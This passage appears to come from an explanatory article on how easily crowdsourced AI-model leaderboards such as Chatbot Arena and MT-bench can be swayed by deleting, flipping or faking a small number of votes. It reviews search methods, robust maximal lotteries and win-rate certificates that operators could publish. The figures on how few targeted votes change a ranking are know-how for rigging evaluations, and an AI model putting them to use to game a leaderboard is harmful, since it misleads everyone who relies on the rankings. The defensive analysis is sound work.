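| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 | 92 | 46 |

MT-bench, the least fragile, uses 80 carefully written questions and mostly expert raters. Fragility also differs partly because of narrow gaps between the leading models. When Huang and colleagues removed every comparison involving the second-place model on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two. But removing the second- to fifth-place models raised this only to 63, or 0.1% of the votes.

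Losing votes at random is much less of a problem than targeted manipulation. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, the top-ranked model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials on the human-voted Chatbot Arena data and in every trial on the other datasets. Confidence intervals measure this kind of random variation, so a narrow interval does not show that a rank would survive a few well-chosen false votes.

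### Why a failed search proves nothing

When the search finds a damaging set of votes, step 4 confirms it exactly, so the leaderboard is certainly fragile. But the search can find nothing even if a smaller damaging set exists, because scoring each vote separately can miss votes that have a large effect only when removed together.

The error can be large. On WebDev Arena, Oyarhoseini and colleagues' search changed the leader by deleting 179 votes, while Huang and colleagues found a set of 18 that was enough. The two groups may have treated ties differently, but Oyarhoseini and colleagues also changed the leader by flipping 12 votes, which suggests that 179 is too high. Flipping a vote is the same as deleting it and adding the opposite vote, so 12 flips should have about the same effect as 24 deletions.

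Huang and colleagues describe MT-bench as robust at the 1% level, but the search can't certify this. An operator can still use the search as a warning before publication.

### Robust lotteries

A leaderboard can report a small set of good models instead of a ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a maximal lottery, which gives each model a probability so that a randomly drawn model wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. A model that beats every other model gets all the probability. If there are three models, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets one third.

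The result can change sharply when the mix of voters changes. Khalaf and colleagues therefore divide voters into groups and allow up to a share ρ of the total weight to move between groups. Their robust lottery maximizes the win rate under the worst such mix, and linear programming can find it quickly. The guaranteed win rate cannot exceed 50%, because a rival could use the same lottery.

In one experiment, LMArena votes were divided into four groups by prompt language. When the lottery did not allow for a different mix of languages, it chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. With ρ = 1, which allows any mix, it chose four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. This raised the win rate in the worst group and lowered it modestly in the best ones.

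Khalaf and colleagues also give a formula for ρ when the only uncertainty is how well a sample represents the true mix. With four groups and 10,000 votes, ρ is 4.7%, and the lottery wins at least about 41% of the time against any rival, with 95% confidence.

This guarantee assumes that the votes within each group are honest. An attacker who submits false votes on Spanish prompts changes the recorded preferences of Spanish speakers, and reweighting the groups does not correct this. A large ρ may help the attacker. If a group supplies 2% of all votes, an attacker can falsify half of the group's votes by controlling only 1% of the total, but with ρ = 1 the lottery must do well even if that group were the whole population.

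Robust lotteries do protect against copied models. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding versions of a model that are no better than the original does not change the other models' probabilities. Their definition also allows more general kinds of uncertainty, so an operator could use it to cover every result that k false votes might produce, but Khalaf and colleagues did not test this.

### What an operator could certify

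An operator can get a simple certificate by ranking models by their average win rate against the others. If every pair has the same number of votes, this gives the same order as Bradley–Terry scores. Flipping one vote changes a model's total by at most one win. Flipping k votes can reduce model A's lead over model B by at most k wins, plus one more for each flipped vote in which A had beaten B.

The table applies this to the example with 129 models and 200 votes per pair, assuming A and B each won about half of their direct comparisons.

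| False votes (k) | Share of all votes | Largest change in one model's win rate | Lead needed to certify that A stays above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 3.9 points | 4.3 points |
| 3,000 | 0.18% | 11.7 points | 12.1 points |

The same limits cover added and deleted votes, because neither changes a pair's win rate by more than a flip does. By comparison, the 95% sampling error for a model with 25,600 votes is only 0.6 points. To allow for 1,000 false votes, an operator should therefore publish each win rate with a margin of about 4.5 points either way.

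Tiers based on confidence intervals are safer than exact ranks. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that changing the order of two models took, on average, 13 times as many altered votes when the models' confidence intervals had to be completely separate. But a model near the edge of a tier can still move to another tier easily. On Search Arena, changing the set of models tied for first required deleting 25 votes, fewer than the 61 needed to change the single leader.

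The operator can certify a weaker claim about tiers with fixed boundaries. If each tier is at least four points of win rate wide, 1,000 false votes can move a model in the example by at most one tier. To prevent copied models from changing the result, the operator should calculate win rates against a fixed set of opponents. Fixing the weight of each language and topic would also limit the benefit of choosing favorable prompts.

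If the site counts at most ten votes per account, k = 1,000 covers an attacker with 100 accounts. A newly listed model with 1,000 votes has no useful certificate at that k, and even 100 false votes could change its win rate by ten percentage points. The operator should publish a wide interval for such a model and leave it out of the tiers until it has many more votes.
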